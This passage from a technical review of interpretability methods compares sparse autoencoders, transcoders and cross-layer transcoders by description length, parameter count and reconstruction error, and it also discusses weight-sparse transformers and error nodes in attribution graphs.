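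Ayonrinde and colleagues count an ordinary SAE decoder as meeting the condition because it adds a fixed direction for each active latent. They exclude nonlinear decoders, in which the effect of one latent can depend on all the others. This also excludes GPT-2 as a decoder, since what the token "bank" contributes at layer 8 depends on whether the text is about rivers or money.

The condition does allow latents to form a tree, in which a latent can be active only when its parent is. Suppose half of all inputs involve animals and half of those animals are birds. An ordinary SAE might have one latent for birds and one for other animals, each active on a quarter of inputs, and their entropies add up to 1.62 bits. A tree has a latent for animals, which takes one bit, and a latent for birds, which takes another bit only when the animal latent is active, so the average total is 1.5 bits. But the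 average number of active latents rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so minimising L0 would select the ordinary SAE's longer code.

Such a restriction is defensible in principle. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the conciseness of an explanation as its length relative to a background theory. If the receiver's background includes the network, almost nothing remains to be sent. Independent additivity specifies a receiver with a person's limited memory, for reasons unrelated to making SAEs score well.

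Independent additivity is a condition on explanations, but a linear decoder guarantees only that the vectors add up. A reader who learned the latents for "toy" and "gun" separately could misunderstand the two together, because a toy gun is not a gun. Ayonrinde and colleagues' own example shows that the test is weak, since they say raw activations are too entangled to interpret but count sending them directly as a code that satisfies independent additivity.

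The restriction also assumes that networks combine features by addition. If some features combine in other ways, an SAE needs extra latents for the combinations, and the code makes the description longer than the network's complexity requires. Description length under this restriction can therefore rank additive dictionaries, but it can't establish that any of them is simpler than the network.

### Several explanations from one dictionary

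Fixing the dictionary does not settle the explanation either. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, and that f₃ happens to equal f₂ − αf₁ for some positive number α. Then the same vector has two descriptions:

f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃

Both descriptions use two latents and are exact, so L0 and reconstruction error cannot distinguish them. (SAE directions have length one, so f₃ would need rescaling, but its activation can be rescaled to match.) If people give f₂ and f₃ different labels, they will explain the same activations in two different ways. This is the incoherence argument against standard SAEs. An encoder returns only one of the two descriptions, but another encoder trained for the same decoder might return the other, and L0 and reconstruction error give no reason to prefer either.

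Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, may contain an example. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 16, three latents roughly satisfy the equation with α = 0.01. Judging by their automatically generated labels, one description is purely about symbols and the other is about expressing inability. But with α that small, f₂ and f₃ would point in almost the same direction, so the example may be better evidence of unreliable labels than of a real choice between explanations.

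Description length can break the tie. Suppose α = 3 and f₁, when active, has strength 1 with probability 1/8 and strength 4 with probability 1/64. Encoding those strengths takes 3 and 6 bits, respectively. If f₂ and f₃ take the same number of bits, the first description is 3 bits shorter. The simple formula L0 × (B + log₂ D) gives both descriptions the same length, so the argument for MDL-SAEs relies on the entropy version.

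The entropy version still partly has this problem, because its probabilities come from activations that some encoder produced. An encoder that tended to use f₃ would make different activation strengths common and could reverse the result. The L1 penalty used to train many SAEs can also break ties by favouring smaller activations, but using it also needs a justification beyond convenience.

### Training on description length directly

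The five-step procedure compares SAEs only after they are trained, which takes a lot of compute, so Ayonrinde and colleagues suggested putting the entropy into the training loss instead. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with latents that are either on or off. Its loss adds two terms to the reconstruction error. One measures entropy from how often each latent is on across a batch of 512 vectors. The other penalises latents that vary together, because adding up separate entropies overstates the total entropy when latents are correlated.

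Cho and colleagues tested the entropy estimate on vectors made by adding random subsets of r fixed directions, so that each vector contained r bits of information. The estimate was close to r with the two extra terms and too high without them. The printed formula leaves out the bits for latents that are off and would give r/2 for directions present half the time, so they presumably used the full entropy in the experiment.

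They then measured the entropy of activations in Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. At a given layer, the entropy rose as the model read more of a passage and then levelled off, reaching a higher value in deeper layers. This fits the idea that each activation vector contains information about the earlier text, which an SAE has to describe again for every token.

The loss still leaves out the decoder. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a term for it. Besides the squared error and an L1 penalty, its loss includes the sum of each dictionary entry's largest activation in the data, so an entry adds to this term only if it is active at least once. The paper interprets the three terms as the code lengths of the error, the activations and the dictionary. The last is only loosely a number of bits, since a dictionary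 entry takes the same number of bits to send whether its activations are large or small.

Training for a short code may also make latents harder to interpret. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study a simplified case in which each vector is a sum of concepts, represented by perpendicular directions of length one. They measure the rate by L0 and do not charge for the decoder. If every latent stands for a single concept, then

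L0 + squared error = average number of concepts present

With three concepts present on average and one concept per latent, an L0 of 2 leaves an error of 1. A latent that merges two concepts that always occur together removes two units of error while adding only one active latent. Limiting an SAE's L0 therefore favors latents that mix concepts that often occur together. Mencattini and colleagues prove that, in their setting, requiring purer latents can never reduce the L0 needed for a given error.

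Two concepts that always occur together might reasonably count as one. The incentive to merge concepts is more worrying when they sometimes occur apart, because a merged latent then misrepresents some inputs. Measuring the rate in bits would not remove this incentive, since one latent for a common pair usually takes fewer bits than two. Independent additivity would not prevent merging either, because a merged latent still adds a single fixed direction to the reconstruction.

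## The size of dictionaries and replacement models compared with the networks they explain

Most published dictionaries that cover a whole network contain more numbers than the network itself, often by a factor of ten or more. Measuring description length per token can obscure this, because the bits needed to send the dictionary shrink to almost nothing per token when spread over enough text. The two sizes can also be compared directly, since a dictionary offered as an explanation of a network replaces one fixed set of numbers with another.

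The parameter counts below are calculated from published dimensions unless attributed to a source. They exclude offsets and thresholds, which would add less than 1%.

### Counting parameters

An SAE with D latents for vectors of d numbers has 2Dd parameters, because each latent has an encoder pattern and a decoder direction, each d numbers long.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes SAEs with up to 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. The largest of these SAEs have 32 latents per dimension and 37.7 million parameters each. One for each of the 12 layers would bring the total to 453 million parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small itself. At the same ratio, an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, would have 73,728 latents and 340 million parameters. Covering all 26 layers would take 8.8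 billion parameters, compared with 2.6 billion in the network.

The ratio is similar in both cases because a standard layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, 4d² in attention and 8d² in the MLP. An SAE with e latents per dimension has about 2ed², so it has more parameters than the layer once e exceeds 6. The SAE doesn't replace any of the network's parameters, because a researcher still needs the whole network to produce the activations.

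Using fewer SAEs can reduce the total size. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* notes that earlier methods for tracing latents through a network put three SAEs in every layer, or 240 for a network of 80 layers, and usually needed more SAE parameters than the network had. It instead proposes four SAEs about ten layers apart. If each had 16,384 latents, the four would have about 470 million parameters, or 5% as many as Gemma 2 9B has. The four SAEs show which latents matter at four points in the network, but not where or how the network computes them.

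Transcoders do replace something. A standard MLP has the same shape as a transcoder, with 4d neurons where the transcoder has its latents, so a transcoder with ten times as many latents as the MLP has neurons is ten times as large. A CLT is larger again because its latents write to several layers. With N latents in each of L layers, it has

encoder parameters = NdL

decoder parameters = NdL(L + 1)/2

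A latent in the first layer needs L decoder directions and a latent in the last layer needs one, so the average is (L + 1)/2.

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer network has 10 million latents. They are spread over 17 layers, because the first layer of that network has no MLP. Each latent has one encoder pattern and nine decoder directions on average, which makes 100 million × d parameters. If the 17 MLPs are of standard size, they have 136d² parameters between them, and the ratio is

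100,000,000d / 136d² ≈ 735,000/d

Anthropic has not published d, the length of the model's vectors. If d is 4,096, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is about 180 times as large as the MLPs it replaces. Even if d were 12,288, as in the largest version of GPT-3, the CLT would be 60 times as large.

Ordinary transcoders with 10 million latents in total would have 20 million × d parameters. The fivefold increase in CLTs shortens explanations. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output falls from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did at least as well as ordinary transcoders for the same training compute, because they needed fewer latents to reach a given performance. They also suspect that one linear map between each pair of layers, shared by all latents, could largely replace the separate decoder directions, which would make most of the extra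 parameters redundant.

### Published dictionaries and their training cost

Several groups have now released CLTs for open networks. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, describe a software library for training them and report results for GPT-2 and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Their formula gives 27.4 billion parameters for a CLT with 48 latents per dimension on the Llama model. Including the directions latents use to write to their own layer, which the formula omits, brings the total to 30.6 billion. The CLT they trained has 32 latents per dimension, not 48.

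Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT on GPT-2 small for *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, to study how the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) list a CLT with 2.5 million latents for Gemma-2-2B in their software library *circuit-tracer*. That figure is the total across layers, since Neuronpedia gives 98,000 latents for one layer.

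The largest open collection is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models and CLTs for the two smallest. *Gemma Scope 2* does not specify whether a CLT's stated width is per layer or in total. The CLT's size in the table is calculated as if the width were the total. If it is per layer, the CLT is 26 times as large. GPU-hours are the running time multiplied by the number of chips.

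| Dictionary | Network | Latents in total | Parameters (billions) | Multiple of network | Published training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE per layer | GPT-2 small | 294,912 | 0.45 | 3.7 | 1 billion tokens per SAE |
| CLT, Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 294,912 | 1.7 | 14 | 209 million tokens, 41 GPU-hours |
| CLT, Goodfire | GPT-2 small | 589,824 | 3.4 | 27 | 100 million tokens |
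| CLT, Draye and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 1.05 million | 20 | 16 | 307 million tokens, 141 GPU-hours |
| CLT, *circuit-tracer* | Gemma-2-2B | 2.5 million | 85 | 33 | – |
| Largest CLT, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B | 524,288 | 8.8 | 9 | – |
| One SAE per layer, 262,144 latents each, McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 16 million | 175 | 6 | – |

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemma Scope 2 involved over a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data. The five networks it explains have about 44 billion parameters in total. But the collection includes many alternative dictionaries for the same activations, so a single explanation would not need them all.

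Training cost depends on the number of parameters and the amount of text. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) estimates the number of arithmetic operations for SAEs and transcoders as

2 × network parameters × tokens + 6 × dictionary parameters × tokens

The first term covers running the network to collect its activations, and the second covers training the dictionary on them. For a network of 7.6 billion parameters, with about 32,000 latents in each of 28 layers and 380 million tokens, the total is 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations.

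CLTs take more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents on Gemma-2-2B, using a billion tokens, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. They estimate 3,844 hours for a CLT with 5 million latents on the 9-billion-parameter version, using 3 billion tokens. By the formulas above, the first CLT would have about 67 billion parameters and the second about 400 billion. They trained their own largest CLTs on about 3 billion tokens for the 18-layer network and 16 billion for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

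A dictionary can be much larger than the network it explains and still take less computing to train, because it trains on far less text. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the first Gemma Scope, with hundreds of billions of SAE parameters, used about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B. The amount of computing used to train a dictionary is therefore a poor measure of how simple an explanation it gives.

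It is also unclear how much of a large dictionary describes the network. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. They counted the latents that had a close match in the other run, in both encoder and decoder. About 9,800 latents had a match when the transcoders had about 32,000 latents, but only 22,000 did when they had a million. The million-latent transcoder has about 5.4 billion parameters, more than the entire network, yet its number of reproducible latents is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A latent that appears in only one run may still respond to something real, but it is hard to argue that it is one of the network's parts.

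### Connections, attention and labels

Parameter totals don't count the fixed connections between latents, though a researcher could in principle read the replacement model's algorithm from these connections. The CLT with 10 million latents has about 47 trillion pairs of latents in different layers. Doubling the number of latents quadruples the number of pairs.

The connections add no bits to the message, because the receiver can compute them from the encoder and decoder. But they give a person more to read, and many of them are meaningless. Each layer of that CLT has about 588,000 latents sharing d dimensions, so their directions interfere, as in superposition. Two latents can therefore have a large connection even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names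 of games, many led to latents with no clear relation to games.

To filter out interference, they multiply the connection Vᵢⱼ between source i and target j by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

Vᵢⱼ × E[aⱼaᵢ] / E[aⱼ]

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two activations and E is an average over a dataset. After this correction, many more of the game latent's strongest connections made sense. But some connections with tiny weights also moved to the top of the list, so the ranking depends heavily on which latents tend to be active together. The correction also handles inhibition badly, because if one latent always switches another off, the two are never active together and the formula gives zero. The averages come from text, not from the CLT's parameters, so a full description of the corrected connections would have to include them too.

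Global connections are easier to interpret in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues restricted the 18-layer network's CLT to 2,931 latents prominent in two-digit addition and could interpret most of the connections, although that many latents still form about 4 million pairs. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed latents that promote answers ending in 5.

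Attention, which accounts for about a third of a standard layer's parameters, is also missing, and sometimes the interesting computation happens there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The attribution graph traced the answer "B" to latents that respond to text following "(B)". It did not show how the network had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. Explaining these patterns requires considering pairs of latents, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to, so the number of possible terms for each attention head again grows with the square of the number of latents.

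A dictionary also needs labels, because a reader can't interpret a latent's directions until someone describes what the latent responds to. Descriptions of 15 words each for 30 million latents would total 450 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 15 working years.

At 12 bits per word, a 15-word label takes 180 bits, while the parameters of an average latent in the Gemma-2-2B CLT take about 535,000 bits at 16 bits each. A label 3,000 times shorter than the latent's parameters is convenient, but it can't specify exactly when the latent will be active.

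Researchers usually test a latent's label by checking how well it predicts when the latent is active. McDougall and colleagues show a language model some passages that activate a latent and some that do not, and ask it to write a label. The model then has to use the label to sort a shuffled list of passages into the two groups. They found slightly lower scores for latents that are active more often. The test ignores how strongly the latent is active and what it does to the rest of the network, so a good score shows only that the label predicts when the latent is active.

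Researchers can check the labels they give latents more strictly on addition, because they can run every possible problem. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled many latents when they relied on example passages. For instance, they had mistaken a latent for adding 6 and 9 for one for sums ending in 5. They expect worse errors in areas where nobody can list all the cases.

Labels can also be accurate but too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became less general as the CLT grew. To explain how the network produces "during", someone has to find and group many latents by hand, so a larger dictionary can lengthen the explanation of even a single word.

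### Why a larger explanation might still be simpler

A dictionary's description length depends on how many bits each parameter needs, as well as on the number of parameters. A dictionary may tolerate coarse rounding, and its latents may be similar enough to compress well. But rounding alone is unlikely to close the gap. To match its network at 16 bits per parameter, the Gemma-2-2B CLT would have to use less than half a bit per parameter, and rounding the network's own parameters would lower that limit further.

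A better defence is that each token uses only a small part of the dictionary. In the CLT with 10 million latents, an average token activates 88. If these are spread evenly over the layers, their encoder patterns and decoder directions contain 880d numbers in total. The MLPs that the CLT replaces use all 136d² of their parameters on every token. With d at 4,096, the active part of the CLT is about 630 times smaller than the MLPs, although the whole CLT is 180 times larger. Finding the active latents still requires checking all 10 million encoder patterns, but a computer can do that.

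A large, simple catalogue, such as a telephone directory, may therefore be easier to use than a short program in which every line affects every other. This applies to a dictionary only if its latents meet the condition of independent additivity. The comparison is weaker when latents interfere with one another or when labels fit only part of a latent's behaviour, and these problems matter more than the number of latents.

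If networks use superposition, an accurate dictionary should have more entries than the network has dimensions, so a large dictionary is not evidence against the method. Nor is it evidence for the method, because a dictionary that splits each feature into a hundred narrow latents would also be large.

### Weight-sparse transformers

If a small network is hard to understand because it is tangled, researchers could try to train one that isn't. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) aimed to make a network's own circuits readable without a dictionary. They trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is not zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

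Researchers tested sparse models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do it when every other component was fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same prediction loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the whole network, including the 9 in the circuit, so a researcher could plausibly find the circuit by reading the weights.

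Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A short description that predicts new mistakes is better evidence that a circuit is understood than the circuit having few connections.

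*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

Sparsity also shortens the description in bits. A sender must transmit the position and value of each non-zero weight. When one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, an efficient code needs about 11.4 bits for each position, and a 16-bit value brings the total to 27.4 bits. A model with 10 million non-zero weights among 10 billion therefore takes about as many bits as a dense model with 17 million 16-bit weights. Adding zeros lengthens the description only slightly, since doubling the total number of weights adds about one bit per non-zero weight. Gao and colleagues found that enlarging a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made it more capable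 and easier to interpret.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If all the extra compute used to run them goes to multiplying by zeros, a sparse model has 100 to 1,000 times as many weights as its dense equivalent, but only 0.1 to 1 times as many non-zero weights. Its description would then be 0.17 to 1.7 times as long as the dense model's. This rough estimate suggests that a readable network's description need not be many times longer than a dense network's, although the descriptions of most CLTs are.

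So far this holds only for small models and simple tasks. Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took a researcher about a day to interpret, and in the more complex ones some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

A new sparse model also doesn't explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP step. They point out that each bridge amounts to an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so this method still needs a dictionary at two points in every layer. If the activation vectors have d numbers in the dense model and D in the sparse one, each bridge has about 2Dd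 parameters. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

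## Charging for reconstruction error and error nodes

An explanation's description length includes its reconstruction error as well as the size of its dictionary, because even the largest dictionaries leave some error. On a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct this error with error nodes, which add the difference between the MLPs' outputs and the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) reconstruction of them. The corrected replacement model then matches the original exactly. It would also match exactly if the CLT had no latents, but each error node would then hold an MLP's entire output, and the explanation would be a copy of the network's activations.

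*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that some of the computation behind the exact match belongs to the error nodes rather than the latents. In a two-part code, the error nodes are part of the data that the model failed to predict, so the sender has to encode them and count those bits in the description length.

### The price of a correction

Sending a Gaussian number of variance σ² with a mean squared error of D takes at least ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits. Suppose a dictionary leaves a fraction s of the variance unexplained, and the sender wants to reduce this to t. If the error is white, meaning equally large in all d directions and uncorrelated between them, every direction needs the same reduction. The price per token is

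(d/2) log₂(s/t)

This is an upper limit for any other error of the same total size. Non-Gaussian errors are easier to compress, and when the error is concentrated in a few directions, the sender can use fewer bits for the other directions.

The bit counts in this section are calculated from this formula and published figures, not reported in the papers. The GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents leaves 7% of the variance in 768-dimensional vectors unexplained. Reducing that to 1% takes up to 384 × log₂ 7, or about 1,080 bits per token, compared with 1,405 bits for the latents. Each further halving of the unexplained variance takes up to 384 more bits.

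Correcting the error can take many more bits for a CLT because it leaves an error at every layer. The largest CLT for the 18-layer network has 10 million latents, 88 of them active on an average token, and a normalised error of 11.5%. At 7 bits for each strength, the active latents take about 2,700 bits. If the network's vectors again have 4,096 numbers, reducing the error to 1% in all 17 MLP outputs takes up to 123,000 bits, about 46 times as many as the latents. The true figure is probably lower, since errors in neighbouring layers are likely to be related, but it would have to be far lower for the latents to make up most of the message.

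A researcher who has the original network can compute the error nodes without receiving any bits, but the explanation then depends on the network it is supposed to explain.

### A linear code at the same accuracy

The same formula gives an upper limit on the bits needed to describe GPT-2's activations without an SAE. When the sender has transmitted only the average vector, 100% of the variance is unexplained. Reducing that to the SAE's 7% takes at most 384 × log₂(1/0.07), or about 1,470 bits. The sender only has to rotate the vector to a suitable set of axes and encode each coordinate with the right precision. The rotation is a table of 590,000 numbers, compared with 19.2 million in the SAE's decoder.

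At equal accuracy, the SAE saves at most about 70 of these 1,470 bits, or 370 if the sender ignores the order of the latents. Most of the nearly 4,000-bit saving over raw activations came from comparing a less accurate description with a more accurate one.

Even this small saving assumes that the variance is spread evenly over all directions. The table includes an invented case in which a tenth of the directions hold 90% of the variance. The totals for the SAE at 1% include the upper limit for correcting its error.

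| Description of one GPT-2 vector | Bits at 7% unexplained | Bits at 1% unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1,405 | 2,483 |
| SAE, ignoring order | 1,103 | 2,181 |
| Linear code, variance spread evenly | 1,473 | 2,551 |
| Linear code, 90% of variance in a tenth of directions | 500 | 1,578 |

The linear totals assume an ideal code. A sender who rounds each coordinate separately needs up to about a quarter of a bit more per coordinate, or 195 bits per vector, which would widen the SAE's lead in the evenly spread case. A better code for the latents would also shorten the SAE's message. These estimates show that the SAE's bit count is weak evidence that it has found the network's features, but they don't establish which description is shorter. The main reason to prefer the SAE is that people can interpret its latents more easily than rotated coordinates.

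### Squared error, prediction loss and training compute

Squared error treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although the network may hardly use some of them. An alternative is to insert the reconstructions into the network and measure how much worse it predicts text. With the GPT-2 SAE, the loss rises from 3.3 to 3.45 nats per token. This is an increase of 0.22 bits per token, which is also how much longer text becomes when compressed with the altered network. The same error requires up to 1,080 extra bits to correct to 1% if the message is the activations, but adds only 0.22 bits if the message is the text.

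Researchers often report this loss as a percentage recovered, where 0% is the loss after setting the activations to zero. This baseline makes almost any SAE look good. If zeroing the activations left GPT-2 guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens, its loss would be 10.8, and the SAE would recover 98% of the difference.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed a stricter measure of reconstruction error. They estimated how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the original model with the SAE inserted. For an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, this was 10% of GPT-4's training compute, although the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure. The figures differ so much because large increases in compute bring only small improvements in loss, so a small increase in loss is equivalent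 to a large cut in compute. The compute measure is easier to interpret than a percentage recovered, but it requires a series of comparable models of different sizes, which few researchers outside the large laboratories have.

Squared error and prediction loss can rank methods differently. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs had a lower prediction loss than other designs at the same squared error, although the two measures improved together when sparsity was fixed and only the dictionary's size changed.

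Shabalin and Piotrowski found a clearer disagreement between squared error and the effect on predictions in Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons in an MLP and passed the result through a trained linear map. This changed the network's predictions less than a transcoder did but had a much higher squared error. Adding more terms to the reconstruction lowered the squared error without improving the predictions. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they trained the linear map for accurate predictions as well as low squared error.

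Penalizing reconstruction error or error nodes does not determine which information a reconstruction preserves. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, gives an example with two reconstructions of the same two-dimensional data. They have equal squared error and sparsity, but each gets a different coordinate wrong, so a linear probe for one variable works better on the first and a probe for the other variable works better on the second. Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an added penalty for changing what linear probes would predict. This reduced the distortion of those predictions by about 11% without increasing squared error. The new SAEs preserved GPT-2's predictions on normal text about as well as ordinary SAEs did, but they did worse on a task in which GPT-2 must identify which of two people receives something.

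*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) found that unexplained variance also poorly predicted whether the effects of separate latents could be combined to explain behaviour. Across six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B, unexplained variance had correlations of −0.11 to −0.01 with mistakes about the sign of the combined effect on three tasks. A direct measure of how well the effects combine had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with these mistakes.

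The right penalty for reconstruction error therefore depends on which message the explanation is supposed to replace. Prediction loss is reasonable for an account of average behaviour, but it gives almost no weight to a rare behaviour, such as a refusal that occurs once in a million tokens. For an account of the network's internal states, the penalty has to count errors in those states, even if most of them have little effect on the next word.

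### Errors in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues report both kinds of error for CLTs. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has three times as many latents as their largest for the 18-layer network, and more than twice as many are active per token. Yet its normalised error is 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer network's CLT.

Without error nodes, the 18-layer replacement model agreed with the original's most likely next token on half of the test prompts, which were short passages from a public text collection. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it didn't measure whether the replacement reproduces the original's mistakes. Agreement can be much higher on other prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from the tasks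 it studies. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts.

Two further scores measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strength of every connection and rescale so that the connections into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled strengths of its connections. Every path traced back from the output ends either at an input token or at an error node.

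The replacement score is the share of total path strength that goes all the way back to the input tokens. The completeness score is the weighted average, across nodes, of the share of each node's direct input that comes from latents or tokens rather than error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight.

Suppose every node in a chain receives 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80 at any chain length, but the replacement score falls from 0.64 for a chain of two steps to 0.41 for a chain of four.

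| Dictionary for the 18-layer network, 10 million latents | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two kinds of dictionary account for almost the same share of each node's input, so the large gap in replacement score is probably due to path length. On the capital-cities prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If those lengths are typical, the chain calculation predicts replacement scores of 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the transcoders, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. A CLT's graph has fewer steps at which error can enter, but this is an advantage only if the network's own computation takes that few steps.

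The gap also affects research outside Anthropic. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen note that several groups have since built their own versions of the method, and that the first release of the *circuit-tracer* library used a separate transcoder for each layer.

Even by the CLT's score, 39% of the influence on the output comes from error nodes, which nobody has interpreted. Neither score is measured in bits, and both take the attention patterns as given. Because they use absolute strengths, they also count two large contributions as influence even when the two cancel out.

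### Whether the error is noise

If the error were noise that the network ignores, an explanation could leave it out without losing anything. Gao and colleagues fitted their measurements best by assuming that some error would remain however large the SAE became. They suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise, which no dictionary could compress.

*SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) tested whether reconstruction error affects the network as random noise would. Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations either with SAE reconstructions or with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions changed the network's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors. The difference remained when he replaced the activations of a single token, so it was not just due to errors building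 up over a passage. For SAEs trained on the output of attention, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Readers of the post questioned the random baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and most of a random vector lies in directions that later layers barely use. An SAE that found the network's real features but got their strengths slightly wrong would concentrate its errors in directions that matter. Later experiments supported this objection. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the effect disappeared in two follow-up studies that moved each activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. SAE errors therefore affect the network about as much as realistic changes to its activations do, which makes them neither unusually harmful nor negligible.

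Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE error vector from the original activation in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. On new data, it explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. They could predict the error's size more accurately, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. The tokens that smaller SAEs reconstructed worst were also the worst for larger ones. These percentages are averages, and as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions, they do not show that most of every error vector is predictable.

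A predictable error may still take many bits to send. The linear map needs the original activation as its input, which the receiver doesn't have. The receiver can predict only the part of the error that follows from the latents already sent. The result could still reduce the number of bits indirectly, because Engels and colleagues interpret it as evidence that SAEs mostly miss certain groups of directions. For example, if half of the GPT-2 SAE's error lay in a tenth of the directions, reducing the total error from 7% to 1% would take at most about 870 bits instead of 1,080.

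The situation is better for transcoders, because a receiver running a replacement model already has the layer's input. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) adds a linear map from the transcoder's input to its output, which reduces the error. The map doesn't lengthen the message for each token, and for a layer of GPT-2 it has only 590,000 parameters. But it is a dense matrix with no labelled parts, so it makes the replacement more accurate without making that part of the layer easier to understand.

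The nonlinear part of the error, which no linear map predicts, is harder to remove. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, it stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew with the number of active latents held fixed. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. A slower, more accurate way of choosing the active latents reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would capture. Yet it increased the network's prediction loss about as much as its size would suggest.

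Some of the linear part seems to consist of features that an SAE could learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs for Gemma 2 9B that were specific to clinical text. Their error was smaller than that of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a smaller share of it was linearly predictable. Narrowing the subject therefore reduced the part of the error that a better dictionary could explain, while the nonlinear part remained.

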